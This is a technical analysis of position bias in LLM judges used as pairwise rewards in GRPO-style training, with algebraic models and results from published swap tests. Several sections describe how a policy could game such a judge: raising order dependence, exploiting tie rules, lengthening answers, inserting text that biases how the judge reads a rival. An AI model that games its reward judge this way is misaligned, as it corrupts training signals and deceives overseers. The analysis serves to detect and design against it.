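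Numerical scores avoid the shrinkage in the middle of the scale. Gondara and colleagues had judges choose among five verdicts, from +2 for a clear win by the first answer to −2 for a clear win by the second. If a judge's score is q + b in one order and −q + b in the other, where b is the bonus for the first answer, then half the difference is q, so b cancels. The estimated b was −0.33 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B and +0.89 for Nemotron-3-Nano. When the same answer filled both slots, Nemotron's mean verdict was +0.92, close to the bonus estimated from different answers, as expected if the bonus is additive.

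The cancellation fails when a score reaches the end of the scale. With b at 0.89 and q at 1.5, the score in the favoured slot should be 2.39, but the judge can give at most 2. The other order gives −0.61, so half the difference is about 1.3 instead of 1.5. This limit weakens the signal for large gaps, whereas averaging probabilities weakens it mainly for small ones.

Coarse scores can also erase small gaps. With q at 0.2, the two scores would be 1.09 and 0.69, and a judge limited to whole numbers might give 1 both times. A longer scale helps less than expected because judges tend to use round numbers. When the same three judges rated single answers from 0 to 100, between 75% and almost 100% of their scores were multiples of five.

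### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which undoes any shrinkage common to the whole group. Suppose an unbiased judge would give four answers rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and position bias leaves each reward only 36% as far from 0.5. The rewards become 0.392, 0.464, 0.536 and 0.608, and their standard deviation falls from 0.224 to 0.080. The advantages after division are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 with or without the bias. In Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, the bias would shrink the advantages to 36% of their size, but any penalty for drifting from the reference model would keep its full strength.

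*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two answers in a group, the division keeps only the sign of the gap between their rewards. The better-rated answer gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1, whether their rewards differ by 0.5 or by 0.001. Averaging over both orders could then shrink the gap to almost nothing without weakening the update, as long as noise did not change the sign.

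But dividing by the standard deviation amplifies the noise along with the signal. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as a true value plus noise and finds that the division is harmful when true values are close together and the noise is large. In its experiments on tasks without a checkable answer, removing the division improved the quality and diversity of the policy's answers. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for agents, proves that the minimum error in GRPO's estimated gradient is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. If shrinkage cuts the standard deviation to 36% of its original value and the noise stays the same, that minimum becomes 7.7 times as large.

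*Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in image generation and calls it "illusory advantage". Reward models that score images one at a time often give similar images nearly identical scores, and dividing by the standard deviation of those scores turns trivial differences into large advantages. The paper instead uses pairwise preferences as the reward. If the pairwise judge has a strong position bias, part of the problem could return, because averaging over both orders makes its rewards for close answers similar again.

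When the judge samples its verdicts, position bias also reduces the noise, but not enough to make up for the weaker signal. For two nearly equal answers, a judge with D = 0.8 gives verdicts with a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in each slot, compared with 0.25 for an unbiased judge. The variance falls to 36% of the unbiased judge's, but the square of the signal falls to 13%. A trainer who uses both orders would need about 2.8 times as many judge calls as with an unbiased judge to tell the answers apart equally well. With a single random order, the trainer would need about 7.7 times as many, because choosing the order at random raises the variance back to 0.25. Swap averaging therefore helps most when the judge is strongly biased and the answers are close, even though it does not restore the lost margin.

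The division also affects how much each prompt counts. For right-or-wrong rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that GRPO weights an improvement by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate on the prompt, so very easy and very hard prompts get the most weight. If the policy's answers would beat a reference 95% of the time under an unbiased judge, they win about 84% of the time with D = 0.8 and random order, and the weight falls from about 4.6 to 2.7.

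Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't correct shrinkage that differs between pairs. Even a constant b shrinks pairs unequally, because close pairs lose a larger share of their margin. Suppose three answers are better than a reference by 0.5, 1 and 3 in log-odds. An unbiased judge would give advantages of −1.06, −0.27 and 1.34. With D = 0.8, averaging over both orders gives −0.89, −0.50 and 1.40. The ranking is correct, but the gap between the two lower answers is half what it should be, so the policy learns less about the difference between them.

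If the position effect differs between pairs, averaging can reverse the ranking. Suppose answer A is better than the reference by 1 in log-odds, and the judge has a position effect of 2.2 on that pair. Answer B is better by only 0.6, but the judge has no position effect on its pair. The averaged rewards are 0.60 for A and 0.65 for B. Dividing by the standard deviation preserves this order, so the update favours B, the worse answer.

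## Theory: when the effect of an answer's content depends on its slot

If a judge adds a constant bonus to whichever answer comes first, the policy can't exploit it, because the wording of an answer doesn't change the bonus. But a judge may respond to the same text differently in each slot. For example, it might reward length in the first answer and ignore it in the second. The policy could then change part of the slot effect by changing the length of its answers.

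When a judge's bias toward some content is stronger in one slot than the other, averaging the log-odds over both orders cancels the difference between the slots. The average of the two slots' biases remains, and the policy can exploit it. Averaging probabilities, or counting flipped verdicts as ties, cancels less and can reward a losing answer for making the verdict depend on the order. These conclusions follow algebraically from a simple model of the judge, not from training experiments.

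### A separate effect in each slot

Let y be the policy's answer and z the answer it competes with. Suppose a feature of the text, such as length or a confident tone, adds a₁(y) to the log-odds in favour of y when y is in the first slot and a₂(y) when y is in the second. The same two functions apply to z. If q is the quality gap apart from this feature and b is the first-slot bonus, the log-odds in favour of y are

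ℓ₁ = q + b + a₁(y) − a₂(z) when y is first, and

ℓ₂ = q − b + a₂(y) − a₁(z) when y is second.

The mean of the two is

q̄ = q + ½[a₁(y) + a₂(y)] − ½[a₁(z) + a₂(z)],

and half their difference is

c = b + ½[a₁(y) − a₂(y)] + ½[a₁(z) − a₂(z)].

The log-odds are therefore q̄ + c in one order and q̄ − c in the other, where c is the pair's order effect, or half its order sensitivity. Both answers contribute to c, which replaces the constant b of the simple model.

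Suppose a judge adds 0.6 for length when a long answer is first and nothing when it is second. Averaging over both orders leaves a length bias of 0.3, the same as if the judge had added 0.3 in both slots. The policy can exploit that bias in either case, and swapping the answers cannot remove it. If the judge instead adds 0.6 in the first slot and subtracts 0.6 in the second, the average has no length bias.

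When the presentation order is fixed, the policy's reward includes the full effect of one slot. The table shows how much the long answer's length raises its log-odds of winning, averaged over the orders in which the judge sees it.

| How the trainer assigns the slots | Judge adds 0.6 first, 0 second | Judge adds 0.6 first, subtracts 0.6 second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's answer always first | 0.60 | 0.60 |
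| Policy's answer always second | 0 | −0.60 |
| Long answers first 80% of the time | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Both orders, averaged | 0.30 | 0 |

A fixed presentation order can sometimes leave less bias than swap averaging. If the judge ignored length in the second slot, a trainer could remove the incentive to write longer answers by putting every policy answer there. However, the trainer would have to know this in advance, and the policy might find some other feature that raises its score in the second slot.

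The third row of the table shows why it is not enough to use each slot equally often overall. Similarly, Liu and colleagues say that when a ranking model is fitted without a position term, balanced orders remove the leading error in the fitted scores only if the balance holds within each judge and each comparison. Without that balance, the effect can be large. In a tournament that Gondara and colleagues ran, the answer listed earlier always took the first slot. Nemotron chose the first-listed of four answers on 67.5% of prompts, compared with the 25% expected without a position effect, although the listing order had almost no relation to quality.

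A length bias that depends on the slot is easy to mistake for a simple position bias. In *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, Wei, He and colleagues (2024) divide the influences on a judge into those that depend on position and those that don't. They argue that measuring position bias with swapped pairs excludes length bias, because a judge that chooses by length alone picks the same answer in both orders. Under this scheme, a length effect of +0.6 in one slot and −0.6 in the other counts entirely as position bias. An evaluator could then conclude that the judge has no length bias, even though the size of its position bias depends on the length of the answers.

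In the logistic model, their measure, the difference between a judge's accuracy in the two orders, also depends on length more than they claim. An order effect of 1 log-odds gives a difference of 0.46 when the judge otherwise rates the two answers equally. If a length bias of 2 log-odds separates the answers, the same order effect gives a difference of 0.22.

### Length difference and total length

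For length, the two effects split in a simple way. Suppose each 100 words add k₁ to an answer's log-odds in the first slot and k₂ in the second. Let L₁ and L₂ be the lengths of the answers in those slots, in hundreds of words. The net effect in favour of the first slot is

k₁L₁ − k₂L₂ = ½(k₁ + k₂)(L₁ − L₂) + ½(k₁ − k₂)(L₁ + L₂).

Swapping the answers reverses the sign of their length difference, so the first term on the right stays with the longer answer and remains after averaging. The total length doesn't change, so the other term stays with the slot and cancels. That term acts like a position bonus that grows as the two answers get longer.

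If k₁ = 0.15 and k₂ = 0, a 400-word policy answer competing with a 200-word answer gains 0.6 when it is first. When it is second, the competing answer gains 0.3 from its length, so the policy's answer is 0.3 behind. The average is a gain of 0.15, which is the length-difference term. The total-length term, 0.45, is added when the policy's answer is first (0.15 + 0.45 = 0.6) and subtracted when it is second (0.15 − 0.45 = −0.3).

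The policy can still raise the total-length term, which matters whenever the trainer averages probabilities. If both answers grow from 200 to 800 words, the length difference stays at zero, but the order effect rises from 0.3 to 1.2. By the shrinkage formula, the averaged preference's response to a small quality gap then falls from 98% to 71% of an unbiased judge's response. A policy that lengthens all its answers would weaken the judge's signal about their quality. Under random order, the larger order effect would also add noise.

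Many models of judges leave this term out. Liu and colleagues include length as the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths, which changes sign when the answers swap. They fit one length coefficient per judge for both slots, which assumes that k₁ equals k₂. Adding the length term alone lowered log loss on questions not used in the fit by at most 0.006 on their four datasets, far less than the position term did. This small gain does not rule out a strong interaction, because a judge that rewards length in the first slot and penalizes it equally in the second has a true length coefficient of zero in such a model.

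An evaluator could test for the interaction by putting the same answer, y, in both slots. The quality gap is then zero, so the log-odds for the first slot are b + a₁(y) − a₂(y). If that sum changes with the length of y, the length effect depends on the slot. Gondara and colleagues ran such comparisons to measure position bias in general. Nemotron returned a tie on only 42.3% of them, so the test could work with its verdicts. DeepSeek and Qwen returned ties on 95.8% and 99.6%, although both favoured the second slot when the answers differed. They may have detected that the texts were identical, or their bias of a third of a point may have rounded to a tie. Either way, the test would reveal little about these two judges.

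### Why a losing answer gains from order dependence

The cancellation of a₁ − a₂ is exact for log-odds, but most trainers average probabilities or verdicts. The expected reward is then

½[s(q̄ + c) + s(q̄ − c)],

the averaged preference of the previous section with the pair's own order effect in place of b. Now that the policy can influence c, the shrinkage towards ½ becomes something it can use.

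Suppose the policy's answer is losing, with an averaged gap q̄ of −1. With no order effect, its reward is 0.27. If the answer raises the pair's order effect to 3 and leaves q̄ unchanged, the judge prefers it with probability 0.88 in one order and 0.02 in the other, for an average of 0.45. The answer is no better, but its reward is as high as if it had closed about four fifths of the gap with no order effect. For an answer that is ahead by 1, the same order effect lowers the reward from 0.73 to 0.55.

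The asymmetry comes from the shape of the logistic curve. A losing answer already has a low chance of winning in the unfavourable order, so it can lose little there and gain much in the favourable order. A winning answer is already likely to win in the favourable order, so it can lose more in the unfavourable order than it can gain in the favourable one. As c grows, the reward of a losing answer approaches ½ but never exceeds it.

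It would also be hard for a piece of text to produce an order effect of 3. If the judge starts out unbiased, the feature would have to add 3 log-odds in the first slot and subtract 3 in the second. Smaller features raise the reward little unless the judge already has a position bias. The table shows how much the reward of an answer with a gap of −1 changes when the answer gains a feature worth 0.6 log-odds. It compares a judge with no first-slot bonus, where the reward starts at 0.27, and a judge with a bonus of 2.2, where it starts at 0.40.

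| Effect of the feature in the first and second slot | Change in mean log-odds | Change in reward, unbiased judge | Change in reward, judge with b = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 and +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.132 | +0.060 |
| +0.6 and 0 | +0.3 | +0.066 | +0.045 |
| 0 and +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.066 | +0.015 |
| +0.6 and −0.6 | 0 | +0.016 | +0.036 |

With the unbiased judge, an ordinary content bias raises the reward eight times as much as pure order dependence does, so training would push a policy much more strongly toward the content bias. With the strongly biased judge, the content bias raises the reward less than twice as much. The effect of the same feature also depends on its slot with that judge, because a gain of 0.6 raises the reward three times as much in the first slot as in the second.

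For small changes, the reward moves by ½[s′(ℓ₁)a₁ + s′(ℓ₂)a₂], where s′ is the slope of the logistic curve and a₁ and a₂ are what the feature adds in each slot. The curve is steepest where the judge gives both answers an even chance. A losing answer is closest to that point in the favoured slot, so features that work there raise its reward most. For a winning answer, features that work in the disfavoured slot have the larger effect, because that is where its chance is closest to even. For example, with a gap of +1 and the same biased judge, a gain of 0.6 raises the reward by 0.061 in the second slot but by only 0.009 in the first.

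The policy's incentive to change c thus depends on the order effect a pair already has, and that effect may not be visible in the judge's average bias. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports significant position bias for both of its judges on 24 of 29 questions. But one judge, GPT-4.1-mini, favoured the first answer on 17 of the 29, which is not significantly different from chance. The study is small, but its results are consistent with an order effect that differs from pair to pair.

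Randomizing the presentation order creates the same incentive, because the expected reward is the same. Averaging log-odds removes the incentive. Averaging numerical scores also removes it, except near the ends of the scale.

### The tie rule turns a sure loss into half a point

The tie rule makes this incentive sharper. With a deterministic judge, an answer that is behind by 1 loses in both orders and gets a reward of 0 as long as the order effect is below 1. Once the order effect passes 1, the answer wins in one order, and the resulting tie raises its reward to ½. At the same point, the reward for an answer that is ahead by 1 drops from 1 to ½.

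Trainers use this rule. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) requires the judge to pick a winner in each order, so a tie can arise only when the two verdicts disagree. *MatrixReward* (2026) lets the judge declare a tie, which gives each answer half a point, and averages the outcomes if the judge sees both orders. An answer that wins one order and loses the other then earns the same reward as one that ties in both, so the reward doesn't show whether the policy has caught up with its rival or has made the judge inconsistent.

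Disagreements between the two orders are common enough to matter. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, the judges chose the same slot in both orders in 15.5% to 21.8% of comparisons, depending on the criterion. The answers were fixed and did not come from models trained against these judges.

For a single pair, raising the order effect doesn't change the policy's reward until the effect reaches the threshold for a tie. Across many prompts the gaps between answers vary, so even a small rise always turns some pairs into ties. This raises the average reward if the policy has more losses than wins near the threshold.

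A large order effect also removes the reward for improvement. When c is 3, improving an answer that is behind by less than 3 does not raise its reward until it is more than 3 ahead.

Discarding flipped pairs can be worse than counting them as ties. Suppose an answer beats one rival by 3 and loses to two others by 1 each, so its average reward is 0.33. If it raises its order effect to 2 in all three comparisons, the verdicts in the two it lost now change with presentation order. Counting those two as ties raises its average to 0.67. Discarding them leaves only the win, which raises the average to 1, the maximum.

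*ConRub-Med* (2026), which trains a model to answer medical questions, uses a variant that calls the pairwise judge only when all eight answers to a question have exactly equal rewards from another source. The code pairs the answers at random, and if the judge's two verdicts on a pair disagree, both answers get a coefficient of zero. A weaker answer could still avoid a negative coefficient by making the judge inconsistent, but only in groups where the main reward did not separate the answers.

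If the judge samples its verdicts instead of always naming the more likely winner, the jump disappears and the gentler incentive from averaged probabilities remains.

### When the first answer changes how the judge reads the second

The functions a₁ and a₂ describe what each answer contributes alone. But a judge reads the second answer after the first, so the effect of one may depend on the other. For example, an answer might open by listing everything a complete reply must cover. If that answer comes first, the judge may check the second answer against the list. If it comes second, the list comes too late to affect how the judge reads the first answer.

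Let h(y, z) be the log-odds that y gains, when it is first, by changing how the judge reads z. In the other order, z is first and y loses h(z, y). The average over both orders contains

½[h(y, z) − h(z, y)].

If each answer affects the judge's reading of the other equally, averaging over both orders cancels the two effects. If y gains 0.8 by going first and z gains only 0.2, averaging leaves y with half the difference, a benefit of 0.3. This can reverse a comparison, because if y would otherwise be 0.2 behind z, it comes out 0.1 ahead.

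Unlike the incentives from averaged probabilities and ties, this one doesn't depend on how the trainer combines the two orders. Averaging log-odds keeps the 0.3 in full, gives winning and losing answers the same gain, and has no ceiling at ½. In general, swap averaging keeps any part of the judge's preference that follows an answer when the answers switch positions. Let F(u, v) be the log-odds for u when the judge reads u first and v second. The average for y is ½[F(y, z) − F(z, y)], however the judge computes F. F(y, z) and F(z, y) can differ because one answer is better, or because one contains a passage that biases the judge against the other.

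*Tampered ML* (2026) offers indirect support for the idea that reading order changes what a judge notices. Its judges chose between an original machine learning proposal and a version with a planted flaw. They often picked the original in one order and the flawed version in the other. For these cases, a separate model checked the explanations the judges gave when they chose correctly. Among the more capable judges, more than 86% of those explanations identified the planted flaw, so most of these correct choices were not lucky guesses.

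Presentation order also often changed the length of a judge's reasoning and its stated confidence, even when the judge chose correctly in both orders. Order can therefore affect the judge's reasoning as well as its final choice. These results do not show that one answer changed the standard applied to the other, since a simple preference for a slot could produce some of the same reversals.

### Who gains against a reference and within a group

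The incentive to learn order dependence is clearest when a policy competes with a strong outside reference, because most of its answers are losing and would gain from a larger order effect. Suppose three answers trail the reference by 1 with no order effect and receive a reward of 0.27 each, while a fourth also trails by 1 but has an order effect of 3 and receives 0.45. The fourth answer's reward is even slightly higher than the 0.44 given to an answer that trails by only 0.25 with no order effect. It is the only one of the four with a positive advantage, and after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, that advantage is 1.73, as large as if it were the only good answer in the group.

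The incentive for order dependence fades as the policy catches up with the reference and reverses once the policy is ahead. A reference from an older model, which the policy soon beats, therefore discourages order dependence. If the current policy writes the reference, as in Xu and colleagues' method, the gaps between the answers stay near zero, where a change in the order effect barely affects the reward. A policy may still learn to create order dependence only on prompts where its answer is likely to lose.

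Many trainers compare the policy's answers with one another instead. In the pairwise baseline of *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), for example, the judge compares all pairs of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward is its share of wins. Any reward an answer gains this way comes from other answers in the group. The table shows the average rewards of four answers with qualities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 in log-odds. The trainer averages probabilities, and one answer causes an order effect of 3 in all its comparisons.

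| Quality of the answer | No order effects | Order effect from the worst answer | Order effect from the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

A feature that causes the order effect lifts the worst answer above the second worst and drops the best answer below the second best. When the feature is equally common in good and bad answers, these gains and losses cancel, so training does not favour it. Even with the feature, the worst answer's reward of 0.36 is below the group average of 0.5. Its advantage is therefore negative, and the update lowers its probability, but by less than for an equally bad answer without the feature. Over time, a policy could learn to add the feature when an answer is going badly, while also learning to write fewer bad answers. However, it has no access to the other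 answers in the group, so it could only estimate whether its own answer is worse.

A passage that changes how the judge reads the next answer raises the reward in both settings, because it helps even when the policy is not losing. Against an outside reference that lacks such a passage, every answer that includes one gains. Within a group, answers that include it gain at the expense of those that don't. Once every answer has it, the benefit cancels, but an answer without it would score lower, so the reward still favors keeping it.

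No published report appears to describe a policy that learned to make a judge's verdict depend on presentation order. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied a similar setting. Its judge compared two solutions from different rollouts and gave 1 to the one it selected and 0 to the other. The policy exploited this judge faster than it exploited the baseline, and the paper concludes that the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. The experiment was preliminary and had no detailed qualitative analysis, so it cannot distinguish an order effect from an ordinary content bias, which would be the simpler explanation.

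A trainer who already judges both orders could check for it with little extra work by calculating c for every pair, provided the judge reports probabilities. A steady rise in the size of c during training would mean that the policy's text was making verdicts more dependent on order. The share of flipped verdicts is a less reliable measure because it also rises when the answers become closer in quality. The rise in c could also be a side effect of longer answers, through the total-length term. To show that the reward caused it, the trainer would need a second run that averaged log-odds, which removes the incentive to raise c for its own sake.

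## Measurements on fixed pairs of answers

A swap test shows a judge the same two answers in both orders and records whether the verdict changes. Researchers use these tests to decide how far to trust a judge's rankings. When the verdict is a training reward, a policy could gain from the slot effect (the effect of an answer's position on the verdict) only if that effect differs between answers the policy might write to the same prompt. Differences between judges, tasks or languages don't help the policy, because it has no control over them.

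Published swap tests show that position bias varies widely between judges and between tasks. The evidence that it also varies between answers is weak and noisy, and none of the tests described here directly measures whether a long or confident answer gains more from one slot than from the other.

### Flips between answers of similar quality

Wang and colleagues compared Vicuna-13B's answers to 80 questions with those of ChatGPT, which was close in quality, and Alpaca-13B, which was much weaker. When GPT-4 was the judge, swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 37 questions in the ChatGPT comparison and 4 in the Alpaca comparison. When ChatGPT was the judge, the counts were 66 and 42. GPT-4's verdict often flipped when the two scores were within one point of each other on a ten-point scale, and rarely when they were three or more points apart.

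A constant bonus for the answer shown first would also produce more flips between close answers, so this pattern is not evidence that the bonus depends on the answers.

With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 2.5% of questions when its answer was shown first and 82.5% when it was shown second. Half the difference in log-odds estimates the bonus for being shown second, at 2.6. Against Alpaca, Vicuna won 37.5% and 90%, which gives an estimate of only 1.4. The bonus may have been smaller against Alpaca. But win rates average over many questions, and the more the quality gaps vary between questions, the more this calculation understates the bonus. Two comparisons are too few to separate these explanations.

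*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) ran swap tests on a much larger scale, with 15 judges and more than 150,000 judgments. On MT-bench, each judge compared answers from 30 models with answers from Vicuna-13B. On DevBench, a set of software design tasks, each judge compared answers from 10 models with answers written by people. Consistency, the share of pairs on which a judge picks the same winner in both orders, rose with the quality gap between the two answers for every judge. In a regression predicting consistency on MT-bench, removing the quality gap raised the unexplained variation by 25%, while removing answer length raised it by 0.1%.

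Part of this link is built into the measure, because Shi and colleagues calculate the quality gap and the consistency from the same verdicts. Their gap is the distance between a model's win rate and ½, with each flipped pair counted as half a win. Let w be the share of pairs that the model wins in both orders and l the share that it loses in both. Without ties, the win rate is ½ + (w − l)/2, so the gap is |w − l|/2. The consistency is w + l, so the gap cannot exceed half the consistency. For example, a gap of 0.4 requires a consistency of at least 0.8 for any judge. The attenuation test of Liu and colleagues avoids this problem because it fixed the quality scores on separate questions.

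A judge that samples its verdicts can contradict itself on a close pair even when the order stays the same, so some flips after a swap have nothing to do with position. Shi and colleagues measured this by repeating some judgments three times. On average, 97% of GPT-4's verdicts on MT-bench matched its most common verdict for the pair, which implies that two verdicts in the same order differed about 6% of the time. Verdicts in opposite orders differed 18% of the time, so sampling explains only a minority of GPT-4's flips.

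Sampling alone can produce a flip rate of at most 67%. A judge with no slot preference picks answer A, answer B or a tie with the same three probabilities in both orders. Its two verdicts then agree with a probability equal to the sum of the squares of those probabilities, which is at least one third. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports flip rates on 1,120 answer pairs of 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. Llama3-8B exceeds the limit, so it must have had a slot preference. The other two rates could occur with or without one.

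### The same judge on different tasks and criteria

A judge that is nearly neutral on one benchmark can have an extreme slot preference on another. The table shows results from Shi and colleagues for six judges. The slot score runs from −1, for a judge that always picks the first slot, to +1, for one that always picks the second.

| Judge | Consistency, MT-bench | Slot score, MT-bench | Consistency, DevBench | Slot score, DevBench |
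|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | +0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 0.82 | +0.01 | 0.76 | +0.22 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.57 | +0.18 | 0.23 | +0.75 |
| gemma-3n-E4B | 0.68 | −0.07 | 0.41 | +0.40 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.79 | +0.05 | 0.12 | +0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | −0.21 | 0.54 | −0.45 |

Llama-4-Scout kept its verdict when the answers were swapped on 79% of MT-bench pairs but only 12% of DevBench pairs, where it nearly always chose the second slot. The benchmarks cover different subjects, but they also use different prompts and baseline answers, and the judge could declare a tie on only one of them. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap. A trainer therefore can't assume that a judge's slot preference on one benchmark will hold for another set of prompts.

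Position bias also varies with the criterion in the judge's prompt. The twelve judges in *PRIMEAPE* compared 2,205 pairs of answers on five criteria. The benchmark's position score counts +1 when a judge picks the answer shown first, −1 when it picks the second and 0 for a tie, averaged over both orders. The score was +0.20 for relevance (which answer better completes the request) but only +0.06 for naturalness (which sounds more human). Human annotators declared ties at similar rates on these two criteria (42.7% and 38.4%), so the answers were not obviously closer in relevance than in naturalness.

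The score varied similarly across languages. It was about +0.20 in English, Norwegian and Spanish and between +0.07 and +0.09 in Hindi, Yoruba and French. The English set has more tasks and older answers, so these differences may not come from the language itself.

A judge can have a position score near zero and still change many verdicts when the answers are swapped. DeepSeek-V3 scored +0.01 on *PRIMEAPE* but kept only 78.0% of its verdicts after a swap. It chose the first slot in both orders for 3.9% of comparisons and the second slot in both for 4.0%, so its slot preferences cancelled in the average. Its other changes involved ties. An order effect that varies from pair to pair would produce offsetting preferences like these, but sampling noise could too.

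In most of these tests, nobody knows for certain which answer is better. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using mathematical proofs written for Lean 4, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Each of its 250 pairs contains a correct proof and a flawed one. The table shows how often each of five judges picked the correct proof when it was in the first slot and when it was in the second. The last column estimates the first-slot bonus as half the difference in log-odds between the two slots, treating all pairs alike.

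| Judge | Accuracy, correct proof first | Accuracy, correct proof second | Mean accuracy | First-slot bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 69.7% | 77% | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.7% | 58.6% | 64% | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 45.7% | 53.4% | 50% | −0.15 |
| RISE-Judge-7B | 33.2% | 58.4% | 46% | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 94.9% | 9.8% | 52% | 2.57 |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write proofs, is very accurate as a judge when the correct proof comes first, but its accuracy averaged over both orders is little better than chance. Swap averaging would remove its large bias toward the first slot and leave a reward with almost no information about which proof is correct. Claude Opus 4.5 also clearly favors the first slot, but its average over both orders still separates good proofs from bad ones.

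GPT-4o leaned towards the answer shown second here, but towards the first on both of Shi and colleagues' benchmarks. This reversal may be chance, because the 7.7-point difference between its two accuracies here is less than twice the difference's standard error.

These differences make it harder to choose a judge and to predict how noisy its rewards will be. But the policy cannot exploit them, because the judge, criterion and prompt are the same for every answer in a group.

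### Whether the author of the answer matters

The slot effect could also depend on which system wrote the answer. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, compared 12 systems with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 questions. Four judges compared each pair of answers twice in each order, for 4,608 verdicts in total. On average, systems won 8.6 percentage points more often from the first slot than from the second. This advantage varied between systems with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and reached 25 points for one system. Anand concludes that the shift is "not a constant that cancels".

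If that spread is real, a policy might change its slot effect by writing more like one system than another. But Anand doesn't estimate how much of the spread is sampling noise, and a rough calculation suggests much of it could be noise.

Each system received 24 × 4 × 2 = 192 verdicts in each order. If all the verdicts were independent and the win rate was near one half, the difference between the two win rates would have a standard error of

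√(0.25/192 + 0.25/192) ≈ 0.051,

or 5.1 points. Twelve systems with identical true advantages would then show a spread of about 5 points. Subtracting the variances leaves √(7.3² − 5.1²) ≈ 5.2 points of real variation.

The noise could be larger or smaller than this. If each judge's second verdict repeated its first, half the verdicts would add no information, and the noise would rise to 7.2 points and explain nearly the whole spread. But both orders use the same questions, so a question that is hard for a system lowers both of its win rates, and the effect partly cancels in the difference. If a quarter of the verdicts flipped and the repeats were independent, the noise would be 3.6 points.

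The system with a 25-point advantage contributes more than two fifths of the total squared deviation. Without it, the standard deviation would be between 5 and 6 points, about what independent sampling alone would produce.

Real variation between systems would still not prove that their writing changed the bonus. A bonus that is constant in log-odds and gives an evenly matched system an 11-point advantage would give a system that wins 10% of the time an advantage of only 4 points. The win rates in Anand's test ranged from 10% to 87%, so some spread would appear even if the judges treated every system's text alike.

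Regressions by Shi and colleagues suggest that which model wrote an answer has little effect on which slot a judge favours. On MT-bench, their final regression did not need to include the answering model. On DevBench, removing the answering model raised the unexplained variation by 1.2%, whereas removing the judge raised it by 135%. These results average over each model's answers, so the slot effect could still differ greatly between individual answers, and a policy would need only one kind of answer with an unusual slot effect to exploit the judge.

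### Reasoning before the verdict

Many trainers ask the judge to write its reasoning before giving a verdict. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* tests how this affects order sensitivity by comparing the judgments from the two orders on RewardBench and MT-bench. Leaving out the reasoning always reduced the mean squared difference between the two orders' judgments, even when it increased the mean absolute difference.

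The mean squared difference gives more weight to extreme cases than the mean absolute difference does. If two pairs each move by 0.4 after a swap, the mean absolute difference is 0.4 and the mean squared difference is 0.16. If one pair moves by 0.8 and the other does not move, the mean absolute difference is still 0.4, but the mean squared difference doubles to 0.32. The result means that judges without written reasoning had fewer extreme order effects, though their typical order effect was not always smaller.

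A plausible reason is that once a reasoning judge has written that one answer is more thorough, it becomes nearly certain of its verdict. In the other order it may write the opposite, which makes the order effect on that pair very large. Averaging probabilities gives a losing answer the most extra reward on such pairs, so a policy might gain more from order dependence when the judge reasons. Nobody appears to have tested this in training.

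Presentation order can also change the judge's reasoning while the verdict stays the same, as in *Tampered ML*. A trainer who logs only verdicts would miss such changes. They affect the policy only if they change the reward, for example by shifting the probability of the final verdict.

A trainer also can't expect to find biased verdicts by reading the judge's explanations. For *PRIMEAPE*, annotators read judges' explanations without seeing the answers and identified which answer each explanation preferred. When the judge's verdict was wrong by human standards, the annotators inferred that wrong verdict from 87% of the explanations and the correct one from 2%. The explanations supported the verdict whether or not it was right. Comparing the verdicts from both orders shows a dependence on order that may not be visible in a single explanation.

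### Length and confident wording

None of these studies estimates the effect of length separately for each slot, or tests whether confident wording helps an answer more in one slot than in the other. Wei and colleagues analysed position and length together in 2024, and separated the two biases by assuming that the effect of length is the same in both slots.

Shi and colleagues come closest to testing whether length affects slot preference. Their regression for which slot the judge favours includes the average length of the answers, so it could detect a preference that grows as answers get longer. On MT-bench, length dropped out of the final model. Removing it raised the unexplained variation by only 0.1% on DevBench and 0.3% on the two benchmarks combined.

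This is evidence against a large effect shared by all judges, but only weak evidence about any single judge, because the regression has one length coefficient for all of them. If long answers strengthened one judge's preference for the first slot and another's preference for the second, the two effects would cancel. A training run usually relies on one judge, so that judge's coefficient is the one that matters. Shi and colleagues leave interactions between such factors to future work.

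An ordinary length bias, which averaging does not remove, is easier to find. The *PRIMEAPE* judges, using verdicts from both orders, chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, compared with 60.2% for human annotators. For overall quality, judges and humans favoured longer answers about equally when the two lengths differed by less than 25%. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges favoured it 9.1 percentage points more often than the humans did. Longer answers also differed in content, so length may not explain all of the judges' extra preference for them.

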